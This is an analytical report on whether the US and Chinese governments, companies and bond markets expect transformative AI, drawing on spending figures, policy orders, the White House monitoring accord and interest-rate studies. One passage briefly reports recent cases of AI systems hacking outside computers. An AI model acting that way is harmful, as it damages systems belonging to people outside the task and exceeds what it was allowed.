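| Money for Genesis | Amount | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's computing and model projects | $320 million | Announced in December 2025 |
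| Energy Department's research awards | $293 million | First 278 projects chosen in July |
| Commitments by all federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Pledges, some for fiscal 2027 |
| Companies' contributions | $2.5 billion | Computing, use of AI models and similar help |
| White House request for AI supercomputers | $1.2 billion | Both chambers refused it |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Up to $467.8 million | Not yet law |

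The figures in the first two rows, from FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*, are the most certain and total $613 million. The department launched much of this work with money Congress had already granted for fiscal 2026. In October it awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, and that money probably came out of the $293 million.

The $5 billion is harder to interpret. The Pentagon expects to contribute more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), but Congress has not yet passed the 2027 budget. In EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the administration describes the agencies' contributions as a mixture of research awards, datasets and facilities. Some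 of that money might have gone to similar research without Genesis.

Congress has been cautious about funding Genesis. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the Senate's draft would cap the mission's funding at $467.8 million. That is less than 1% of the $54.2 billion the same draft would give the Energy Department. Darío Gil, who runs Genesis, says the mission is "limited by funding". The department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said in April that it was hard to define how much money the mission needed.

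The companies' $2.5 billion in contributions may have cost them much less. If they valued their help at the prices they charge, and earned nearly seven dollars for each dollar of computing, as Anthropic does from its customers, the help would cost them about $360 million. But while computing is scarce, they also give up sales to paying customers. Whatever the cost, the contributions give them a chance to win government scientists as users.

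The administration also wanted to cut other science. It asked Congress to reduce the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. It also sought a 13% cut, or about $1.1 billion, at the Energy Department's Office of Science. The two cuts total $5.9 billion in one year, more than the rounded total that all the agencies have pledged to Genesis. Officials who expected AI to replace scientists might make that trade, but an administration that simply wanted a smaller budget would have proposed the same cuts. Genesis also depends on universities, which lead 168 of its first 278 projects.

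### What Genesis is for

The Energy Department wants to double the productivity and impact of American research. Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor". If research productivity doubles in ten years, it grows by

2^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 7.2% a year.

Sustained over a decade, that would be a remarkable achievement. It would also be very slow compared with recursive self-improvement.

By July the agencies had listed 33 problems for Genesis to work on. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* describes plans to study the causes of chronic disease, improve the electricity grid, and design and test parts for conventional and nuclear weapons faster. The largest of the first 278 projects is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear power stations faster and run them more cheaply.

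A few projects come closer to AI improving AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026), the physics laboratory Fermilab hopes to cut the time it takes to design some chips from months to minutes, and Argonne National Laboratory will use AI to write and check software for supercomputers. Fermilab's chips are meant for extreme cold and radiation, and Argonne's software is for scientific computing. Better tools for designing chips or writing software could eventually help AI developers, but neither team is trying to build an AI that designs its successor.

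### Manhattan and Apollo as shares of the economy

The Manhattan Project cost about $0.94 billion in 1944, its most expensive year, when American output was about $224 billion. Its share of output was therefore

0.94 / 224 ≈ 0.42%.

Apollo, the programme that landed people on the Moon, cost about $3.0 billion in 1966, its peak year, when output was about $813 billion. That gives

3.0 / 813 ≈ 0.37%.

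American output is now about $32 trillion a year. If federal agencies spent the whole $5 billion they have pledged to Genesis in a single year, the share would be

5 / 32,000 ≈ 0.016%.

Even on that generous assumption, Genesis is about one twenty-fifth the size of either programme at its peak. The Senate's draft would give it 0.0015% of output. The government would have to spend about $134 billion in one year to match the Manhattan Project's share in 1944. The Pentagon's $116 billion request for AI and autonomy would have come fairly close if Congress had granted it.

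Private companies passed that level long ago. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan about $730 billion of capital spending this year, equal to 2.3% of American output. That is more than five times the Manhattan Project's share, although some of the money will pay for data centres abroad.

The government's small share of AI spending doesn't prove that officials doubt AI will be transformative. In the 1940s nobody could finance an atomic bomb by selling it to the public, so the government had to pay. Companies can sell AI, and a government that expected AGI could reasonably let them build it. But the government would then need some way to control the result, or at least to secure its own access.

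The Manhattan Project was also secret, so a modern version could be absent from public budgets. It would be hard to hide, though, because a project spending $134 billion a year on computing would need a large part of the world's supply of AI chips, and the companies that make them report their sales to investors.

### Stargate is private money

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025 with Altman, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank. The companies said they would invest $100 billion immediately and $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, none of it federal money. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX were the first shareholders, and they planned to borrow much of the remaining money. Trump promised emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity.

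The companies did not have $500 billion when they announced the plan. Musk, who was then advising Trump, claimed that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion, but Altman denied this. By September 2025 OpenAI was using the first computers at Stargate's main site in Abilene, Texas. That month it announced five more sites, three with Oracle and two linked to SoftBank. The new sites brought Stargate's planned capacity to nearly seven gigawatts and its planned investment to more than $400 billion over three years, but most of that capacity had not yet been built.

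Stargate is a private plan, so it does not belong in a total of federal spending. Including it would also count much of the plan twice, because OpenAI's forecasts of its computing costs already include the cost of using these data centres. Trump's part in the announcement is weak evidence of whether he expected AGI, since presidents like to announce large investments in any industry.

### What officials have said and done

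Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, made a much more definite prediction in March 2025, when he told the journalist Ezra Klein on a podcast that he expected extraordinarily capable AI within a couple of years, and probably while Trump was president. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit such AI. At least one senior official with access to government briefings therefore expected something like AGI soon. Buchanan had left office before the interview, so he wasn't trying to win money from Congress.

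He also pointed out that the Defense Department had not paid for this technology, as it had for most earlier revolutionary technologies. The Biden administration did not try to change that. In January 2025 Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres, but the companies had to pay to build them. His limits on exports of advanced chips to China are better evidence of concern, because they reduce American companies' sales. But a government worried only about better missiles and code-breaking might have imposed the same limits.

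Trump later loosened those limits. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. He probably would not have made that bargain if he thought computing power would soon decide a race for superintelligence. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but that benefit takes years to build up.

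Trump's officials have still made large claims about AI. In their AI Action Plan of July 2025, they predicted an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. That sounds like transformative AI, but most of the plan deals with more ordinary matters. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes it as nearly a hundred federal actions to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in diplomacy and security. The plan also recommends that the Labor Department study AI's effects on jobs and prepare for a range of scenarios. Such a study would make sense whether the government expected upheaval or slow change.

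### Renaming AI

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, but he did not say that superintelligence in the usual sense had arrived. Under the order, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers exactly the technologies that the law already called artificial intelligence, so a simple spam filter could qualify.

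Hindustan Times attributes the change to an attempt to improve AI's image. In a poll it cites, 71% of people wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The new term soon spread to routine announcements. For example, ExecutiveGov's October article on the Genesis awards describes a plan to use "SI" to extract rare-earth elements. Mentions of superintelligence in federal documents from September 2026 onwards therefore reflect compliance with the order more than any change in expectations.

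### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

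1. Each company will monitor its models in training and use, especially for skills in hacking and in making biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team will check that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor will check it too.
4. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

These promises would be useful if AI soon began to improve itself, because the companies say they will watch models during training as well as after release. But they also make sense for current systems. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) describes recent cases of AI systems hacking outside computers, which the companies specifically promised to prevent.

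The Accord created no legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it imposes no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government will not appoint a common auditor and has not set a single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories did accept that turning the promises into law later might make sense.

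After a meeting with officials in early December, the companies promised to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The White House said they wanted the independent committees to meet by 31 January 2027. This timetable is faster than most regulation, but it is not legally binding.

An earlier order was also voluntary for companies. In June Trump asked AI developers to give the government about a month's access to advanced models before release. A draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The shorter period is hard to interpret because officials who expected AI to improve itself would want more time to examine each model, but they might also fear that two extra months would let China catch up.

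Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. He had said in September that he would model it on the Space Force, a military service with its own budget, but he mentioned no budget when he created the new force. He put four officials in charge, all of whom already have demanding jobs. Jay Clayton, the chairman, directs national intelligence, and the others run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and the government's personnel office. In his announcement, Trump said that many people think AI is "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", but he did not say when it would have such an effect.

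The Force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the report's subjects, including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, threats to energy and water supplies, and the possible harm from too much regulation. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk. A separate Justice Department task force will coordinate cases involving fraud, foreign misuse of AI and other crimes, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

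None of the reported subjects is specific to a singularity. A government preparing for one would have to decide, for example, who could order a laboratory to stop training a self-improving system, whether to take control of data centres in an emergency, and how people would live if wages collapsed. "Standards for advanced models" might cover the first, and officials could be secretly planning for the others.

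The lack of a published plan is informative because planning is so cheap. Suppose that mishandling a singularity would cost the United States a year's output, or $32 trillion, and that $100 million spent on planning would reduce the chance of mishandling it by one percentage point. If p is the chance of a singularity, the planning is worth paying for when

p × 0.01 × 32 trillion > 100 million, or p > about 0.03%.

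Anyone in government who gave a singularity even a 1% chance should therefore want a plan. Officials may think the chance is lower, or may never have seriously considered the question. They may also worry that publishing a plan would frighten voters who already dislike AI.

The Force may still propose a legal duty for AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Hindustan Times reports that its charter includes considering whether to require this. Only Congress could make most such duties permanent, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised the Force for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

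## China's state plans and company spending

The commissioners who wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI feared that China would build it first, and American companies often give the same reason for building quickly. If Chinese leaders expect a singularity, their budgets and plans should contain some sign of it.

### What the state has promised

The Chinese state supports AI mainly through investment funds, which buy shares in companies, and through state-owned banks. The dollar figures below use the November 2026 exchange rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

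| Instrument | Announced sum | Start | What the sum is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund | 344 billion yuan ($51 billion) | May 2024 | Capital that shareholders agreed to pay in |
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | January 2025 | Capital that partners agreed to pay in |
| State venture guidance fund | 1 trillion yuan ($149 billion) | December 2025 | Target, mostly for other people's money |
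| Bank of China's AI programme | 1 trillion yuan ($149 billion) | January 2025 | Loans and other finance over five years |
| Shanghai's AI vouchers | 1 billion yuan ($0.15 billion) | July 2025 | Subsidies, 60% of them for computing |

These sums add up to 2.4 trillion yuan, or about $360 billion, but that total overstates the money set aside for AI. It counts some money twice because the chip fund is one of the AI fund's founding partners. The central government is putting only about 100 billion yuan into the guidance fund and hopes that local governments, state companies and private investors will supply the rest. That fund also backs quantum computing, hydrogen and other industries. The total also includes Bank of China loans, which the bank expects borrowers to repay.

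The money is also spread over many years. The chip fund has a life of 15 years and the guidance fund 20. If both raised their full amounts and invested them evenly, they would spend

344 / 15 + 1,000 / 20 ≈ 73 billion yuan a year,

or about $11 billion, and only part of that would go to AI. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, spent 81.4 billion yuan on capex between July and September 2026 alone, according to Reuters' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*.

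Local support is harder to add up, because it comes from many authorities and much of it isn't cash. Cities run their own investment funds. Shanghai's vouchers let companies rent computing at a discount, and some provinces have cut electricity prices for data centres that use Chinese chips. Bank of America's analysts estimated in 2025 that Chinese capex on AI would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year, including about 400 billion from government. That government portion is more than five times the yearly figure for the two national funds. Estimates of government spending can fall almost anywhere between those two figures, depending on whether they include local funds, state-owned companies and general support for chipmaking.

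China's output in 2025 was about 140 trillion yuan. The two funds would spend 0.05% of that a year, which is tiny beside the Manhattan Project's 0.42% in 1944. The Bank of America estimate is 0.29%, which is much closer. Because the estimates differ so much, the size of state spending can't settle what the government expects, and it is more useful to ask what the money is for.

### AI Plus and the five-year plan

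In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets for the adoption rate of intelligent devices, AI agents and similar applications are above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, but it gives no method for measuring adoption. Its goal for 2035 is for China to have become an "intelligent economy and intelligent society". These targets are for the use of AI and don't commit the government to any particular spending.

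The State Council expects AI to bring a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces and to reshape how people work and live, which comes close to predicting transformative AI. But it does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and most of its measures aim to get existing industries and services to use AI. Its main target for 2030 is wider use of agents, and officials would have little reason to choose that target if they thought AI would be redesigning itself by then.

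In October 2025, the Communist Party published recommendations that set the direction of the current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030. The party wanted China to "seize the commanding heights" in industrial applications of AI. It reserved "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in fields such as chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. That list doesn't include AI models, although better chips would help any AI programme. The recommendations don't mention AGI.

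In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, said that China should attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. Translating it as AGI makes the statement sound much more like the start of a race. Two years later Xi Jinping told the Politburo that work on AI should be strongly oriented towards applications.

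### Seven times less than the Americans, or five

Company spending in China is much larger than the national funds but small by American standards. UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu will together spend about $100 billion on capex in 2026. They spent a little over $50 billion in 2025 and about $35 billion in 2024. The four big American companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, about seven times the Chinese total.

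That estimate may be too low. The Straits Times' *ByteDance gets $37.6b loan, Asia’s second-largest in 2026* reports that ByteDance, which is private and publishes no accounts, was considering spending up to $70 billion. Tencent has spent about $25 billion in nine months and expects to stay near that pace, which would mean roughly $35 billion for the year. Alibaba would also spend about $35 billion in a year at the pace of its last two quarters. Those three figures add up to about $140 billion, about a fifth of the American total.

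The research firm TrendForce expects the four Chinese companies and five American ones to spend a combined $957 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Subtracting Wachter and Wachter's $755 billion for the American five gives only a rough estimate of $200 billion for the Chinese companies, because even a slight difference in how the two sources define capex could cause an error that is large relative to the Chinese figure.

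Relative to revenue, some Chinese companies are spending as heavily as American ones. Tencent's capex was 39% of its revenue in the third quarter, the same share as Amazon's. Its free cash flow was −69.1 billion yuan, though The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) notes that it would have been +16.9 billion without advance payments for computing. Alibaba's capex rose 60% from a year earlier to 50.5 billion yuan, or 19% of revenue. Alibaba attributed the increase to customer demand, more expensive components, the extra processors that AI agents need, and the timing of purchases, as Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) reports.

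ByteDance may make the largest investment. It is in preliminary talks about data centres of five to six gigawatts in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, that could cost up to 960 billion yuan ($143 billion), according to Ekonomim's *TikTok’un sahibi ByteDance’tan Çin’de dev yatırım*. They would roughly double its capacity in China. ByteDance's revenue rose by around 30% in the first half of 2026, but its net profit fell to $20 billion as it invested in AI, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

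Baidu's spending on research and development, by contrast, fell by 7% in the third quarter (Baidu, 2026). The company has bought back $373 million of its own shares this year and plans to pay its first dividend. Managers who expected a near-term singularity would probably have invested that money in AI instead. However, Baidu's online advertising revenue fell by 22%, so its caution may have more to do with a weak business than with its view of AI.

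Tencent's plans for 2028 are also hard to reconcile with expecting an early singularity. Yicai's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026) reports that Tencent's managers expect cash spending on capex to stay near its peak through 2027 and then decline. Martin Lau, the company's president, explained that by 2028 Tencent could use data centres it had already built, equipment should be much cheaper, and the same machines would do more work each year. As with Oracle, that would be a strange time to cut back if he expected a singularity, especially with equipment getting cheaper. The managers' hopes for WeChat's new AI assistant are also fairly modest. They think it would be worthwhile if it added 10% or 20% to the several hundred billion yuan WeChat brings in each year.

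But when investors asked when Tencent's AI products would make a profit, Lau said nobody knew, because this was a once-in-a-generation technological revolution, according to HK01's *騰訊業績會｜AI算力受限拖延模型研發 資本開支料28年始回落*.

### How much do chip controls explain?

Chinese companies spend less on AI than American ones, in large part because the United States won't let them buy the best chips. Lower expectations of AI might also contribute to the gap.

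American controls have tightened again since Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China. Nvidia said in November that it was no longer shipping its Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba's AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*. Chinese companies could also use advanced chips by renting them in foreign data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that such renting could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

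On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop most remote use of US AI chips abroad by Chinese companies. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give Chinese companies more than the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is very little for a company training a leading model. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil generally need a licence too.

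Alibaba reacted within three days. In September it had announced plans for more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, now says the company may lower both that target and its overall investment because of changes in computing policy. Wu kept his target of more than $100 billion in cloud revenue from outside customers by 2030. His view of demand evidently hasn't changed, so the likely cut reflects how much computing capacity Alibaba can get.

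A lack of money doesn't seem to be limiting spending. Banks offered ByteDance more than $30 billion when it sought to borrow $20 billion, at one of the lowest interest margins a Chinese technology company has paid on such a loan. According to UDN, Goldman Sachs found in July that Chinese customers were slow to fill new data centres, partly because both imported and Chinese chips were scarce.

The controls also make dollar comparisons misleading. Goldman estimates that Chinese chips need two to four times as much capital spending as imported ones for the same computing power. Suppose a company spends half its chip budget on Chinese chips that cost three times as much. Each dollar then buys

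0.5 + 0.5 / 3 ≈ 0.67

as much computing as it would if the company could import everything. On that assumption, $100 billion of Chinese spending buys what an American company could get for $67 billion. Scarcity therefore holds spending down by limiting what companies can buy, and pushes it up by making each unit cost more. Nobody can read the companies' expectations directly from the total.

Lau says the chip shortage may delay Tencent's next model, but that Chinese chips are good enough for running models once they are trained. Tencent has seen no damage to its cloud business. A company that mainly wants to put AI into office software and shopping apps can tolerate those limits for a while. A delay in training the next model would be much more serious for a company trying to build superintelligence first.

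Beijing has also encouraged companies to use Chinese chips. ByteDance raised its planned 2026 capex by at least 25% and gave Chinese chips a larger share of the budget, partly because Beijing wanted it to (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). A government that expected a decisive breakthrough within two or three years would want its companies to use the best chips available now. Steering them towards worse chips makes more sense if leaders expect a long contest and see reliance on American suppliers as the greater danger. The November rule suggests that they were right to worry about this reliance, whatever they think about AGI.

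### Founders who do aim at AGI

Some leaders of Chinese AI companies are as ambitious as their counterparts in California. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that AGI might arrive in two, five or ten years, and in any case within our lifetimes. He also said that DeepSeek's problem had "never been money" but the embargo on advanced chips.

DeepSeek now seems to be backing this with a large investment. Ekonomim reports that it is developing a data centre of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab. The article's rule of thumb is 160 billion yuan per gigawatt, so the centre would cost around $24 billion once it was full of chips. This is an enormous sum for a laboratory that lets anyone download its main models for free, and it is some of the best evidence that a Chinese company is spending to reach AGI. But DeepSeek also sells access to its models, and it would need a lot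 of computing to serve many customers.

Wu has gone further than Liang. At Alibaba's annual cloud conference in September 2025, he described AGI as a certainty and only a starting point. He said the company's ultimate goal was superintelligence that could surpass people in every respect and improve itself, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Of the four American companies, only Meta talks to investors in even roughly similar terms.

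When Wu discusses money with investors, he describes a cloud business. He says Alibaba can recover the cost of its AI computing within three years, and expects its cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. He wants $100 billion of outside revenue in 2030, a little over half of what AWS already earns, and is aiming for a profit margin of 20%. Wu may still believe what he says about superintelligence, but ordinary cloud sales are enough to justify the investment he has described to shareholders.

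He is also willing to wait for Chinese technology. He expects Alibaba to train its models mainly on chips designed by its own unit, T-Head, in 2027 and 2028, according to HK01, and thinks nearly all Chinese models will eventually depend on domestic chips. T-Head's chips are slower than Nvidia's best, so this plan makes more sense for a company that expects to be competing well into the 2030s than for one that expects somebody to win the AI race in 2028. However, Alibaba has had little choice but to rely on domestic chips since November.

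### A race to AGI or a programme of applications?

William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in 2025 that Chinese scientists and state-backed institutes were pursuing several routes to AGI, including AI modelled on the brain, because many of them doubted that large language models would lead to it. If they are right, data-centre spending is a poor measure of China's ambitions, because research on the other routes may need far less computing. It would also explain how a government could want AGI without trying to match American capital spending.

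Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued the same year that the race to superintelligence was largely an American idea. He found little evidence that China's leaders were pursuing superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. The AI Plus targets, Xi's emphasis on applications and the pressure to buy Chinese chips all support his argument. On this view, China wants AI, much as it wanted high-speed railways and electric cars, to make its economy more productive and less dependent on other countries.

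The two sides are often talking about different people, so they disagree less than it appears. Liang and Wu want to build AGI, and some state institutes are doing research towards it. But the institutes' existence doesn't show that the leadership expects them to succeed soon, since governments pay for plenty of research that may take decades, such as nuclear fusion. To show that the Chinese state is racing, an analyst would have to show that it is giving up something else it wants to get AGI earlier. On chips it has done the opposite, accepting slower progress now to become more self-reliant.

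A secret military programme would weaken this conclusion. A very large one would be as hard to hide as an American one, because it would have to take chips from companies that are already complaining about shortages, but a small research effort would be much easier to hide.

The American and Chinese governments don't agree on what to call AI. After a meeting between Trump and Xi in September 2026, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and said that both sides had accepted the term, Axios reported. China's own statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of "Super Intelligence" but continued to use "AI". Trump's renaming order came the same month, so the American name reflects his preferred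 wording more than a forecast.

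## What bond prices, share prices and surveys say investors expect

Companies and governments spend on AI partly to beat rivals. A pension fund that lends money to the US government for 30 years isn't trying to beat rivals or promote an AI model, but the interest it demands should depend on what it expects those 30 years to be like. Some economists therefore look in the bond market for signs that investors expect a singularity.

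### Why people who expect to be rich or dead save less

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. People save partly to have money when they need it more. Someone who expects to be far richer or dead in ten years has little or no reason to save now. If enough people expect either outcome, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract money.

Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to a person who consumes c. The number γ measures how quickly money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, a person who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. People are also impatient, so they discount next year by a rate ρ. Saving a dollar costs c₀^(−γ) today and returns 1 + r dollars next year, when consumption is c₁. People are content with their savings when the cost equals the benefit:

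c₀^(−γ) = (1 + r) × c₁^(−γ) / (1 + ρ).

If consumption grows at rate g, this becomes 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ. For small numbers that is roughly

r = ρ + γg.

Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. If growth next year is certain to be 2%, the interest rate is about 3%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of 30% growth. The saver has to average the value of a dollar over both outcomes, which gives

1 + r = 1.01 / (0.9 / 1.02 + 0.1 / 1.30) ≈ 1.053,

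or a rate of about 5.3%. Putting the average growth rate of 4.8% into the short formula would give 5.8%, which is too high, because savers care most about the ordinary future in which they would need the money.

The risk of extinction has a larger effect. With 2% growth and a 10% chance that nobody will be alive next year to spend the money, the rate would have to be about 14.5%.

A long loan spreads the effect over more years. Suppose growth is 2% for five years, and there is then some chance of a boom in which it runs at 30% for the next five. The same method gives these yearly rates on a ten-year loan:

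| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 16.3% |

If investors generally thought a boom was as likely as not, the effect on interest rates would be obvious. A 10% chance would raise rates by less than a percentage point, and other influences on rates could easily hide an increase that small.

### The case that investors don't expect it

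Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the best-known version of this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.) They pointed out that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would arrive.

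The argument holds only if growth and interest rates move together in practice as well as in theory, and earlier studies had found a weak or even negative link. In a later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the three economists measured real rates directly, using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. They found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada were followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They found a similar link using surveys of expected inflation in 89 countries, and in how rates responded to changes in growth forecasts and to valuable new patents.

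The long-horizon comparisons rest on little data. The American figures run from 1999 to 2022, so they contain only about four 20-year periods, nearly all of which overlap. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their observations aren't independent. They also define transformative AI as causing growth of more than 30% a year, which none of these countries has come near, so the link has to hold far outside the observed range.

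Expectations of transformative AI might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. People who expected growth to bring more of the same food and furniture would see little point in saving. But if they expected treatments that add decades to life, and that nobody can buy yet, they might save heavily to afford them.

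### What happened when new models came out

Interest rates depend on many things besides AI. An event study reduces this problem by measuring only changes around particular dates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) used this method on AI model releases in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Their first version covered 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024. By July 2026 they had extended it to 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to the end of 2025.

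Yields on government bonds (the interest rates buyers earn at current prices) fell after new AI models were released. Yields on some long-term bonds were more than 0.1 percentage points lower on average, and they stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-protected bonds showed the same pattern. If the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth was nearer, yields should have risen.

Other events happened around those dates, including the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before GPT-4 came out. To test whether the fall in yields could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi measured yields around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. For a window from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after, the probability of falls as large as the real ones occurring by chance was about 4%, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For a window twice as long, it was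 13%, which is too high to be convincing.

They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. For 17 of the releases, forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer, and yields fell clearly. For the other 13, forecasters moved the date further away, and yields barely changed. This difference makes it more likely that investors were reacting to AI, but it also makes the direction of their reaction harder to explain, since yields fell most around the releases that looked like good news for AI progress.

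Under the textbook formula, lower rates mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of something extreme, but few people would accept either explanation here. With γ at 2, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points, most of a rich country's normal growth. Alternatively, the yearly chance of extinction or of a world without scarcity would have fallen by a total of 2.93 points, which is possible only if investors had initially put that chance at 2.93% or higher.

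Andrews and Farboodi tested whether changing beliefs about extreme outcomes could fully explain the movements in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds would be equally worthless if everyone were dead or had all they wanted, so a change in the chance of such an outcome should move both prices by the same percentage. But ordinary long-term bonds gained relative to inflation-protected ones, so investors must also have changed their minds about futures in which money still matters, perhaps by expecting less inflation.

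Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download and modify, such as Meta's Llama. His sample had 23 of these open models and 24 closed ones, released between late 2022 and 2025. He also used a window of 15 trading days on each side. These are his estimates for 30-year bonds, in percentage points:

| | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
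|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary government bonds | Fell 0.13–0.18 | Rose 0.11–0.15 | 0.27–0.30 |
| Inflation-protected bonds | Fell 0.07–0.10 | Rose 0.07–0.09 | 0.15–0.18 |

When he pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. His firmest result is the gap between open and closed models. But the rise after open releases is sometimes hard to distinguish from the general trend.

Open and closed models use much the same technology, so it's hard to see why only closed ones would make a singularity less likely. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who profits. Thousands of companies can build on an open model, and may borrow to do it, which would push rates up. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought Metaculus forecasts forward and those that pushed them back. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, although his sample was different. For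 now, the two studies are decent evidence that bond investors react to AI news, but we can't learn much from them about how investors interpret it.

### Saving for a share of the machines

The simple formula assumes people who expect a boom will save less. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, describes a reason to save more. In his model, AI takes over all human work, and the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. Households that own more capital when that happens get a larger share. If the shares are proportional to wealth, a household 10% richer than another gets 10% more of the AI's labour.

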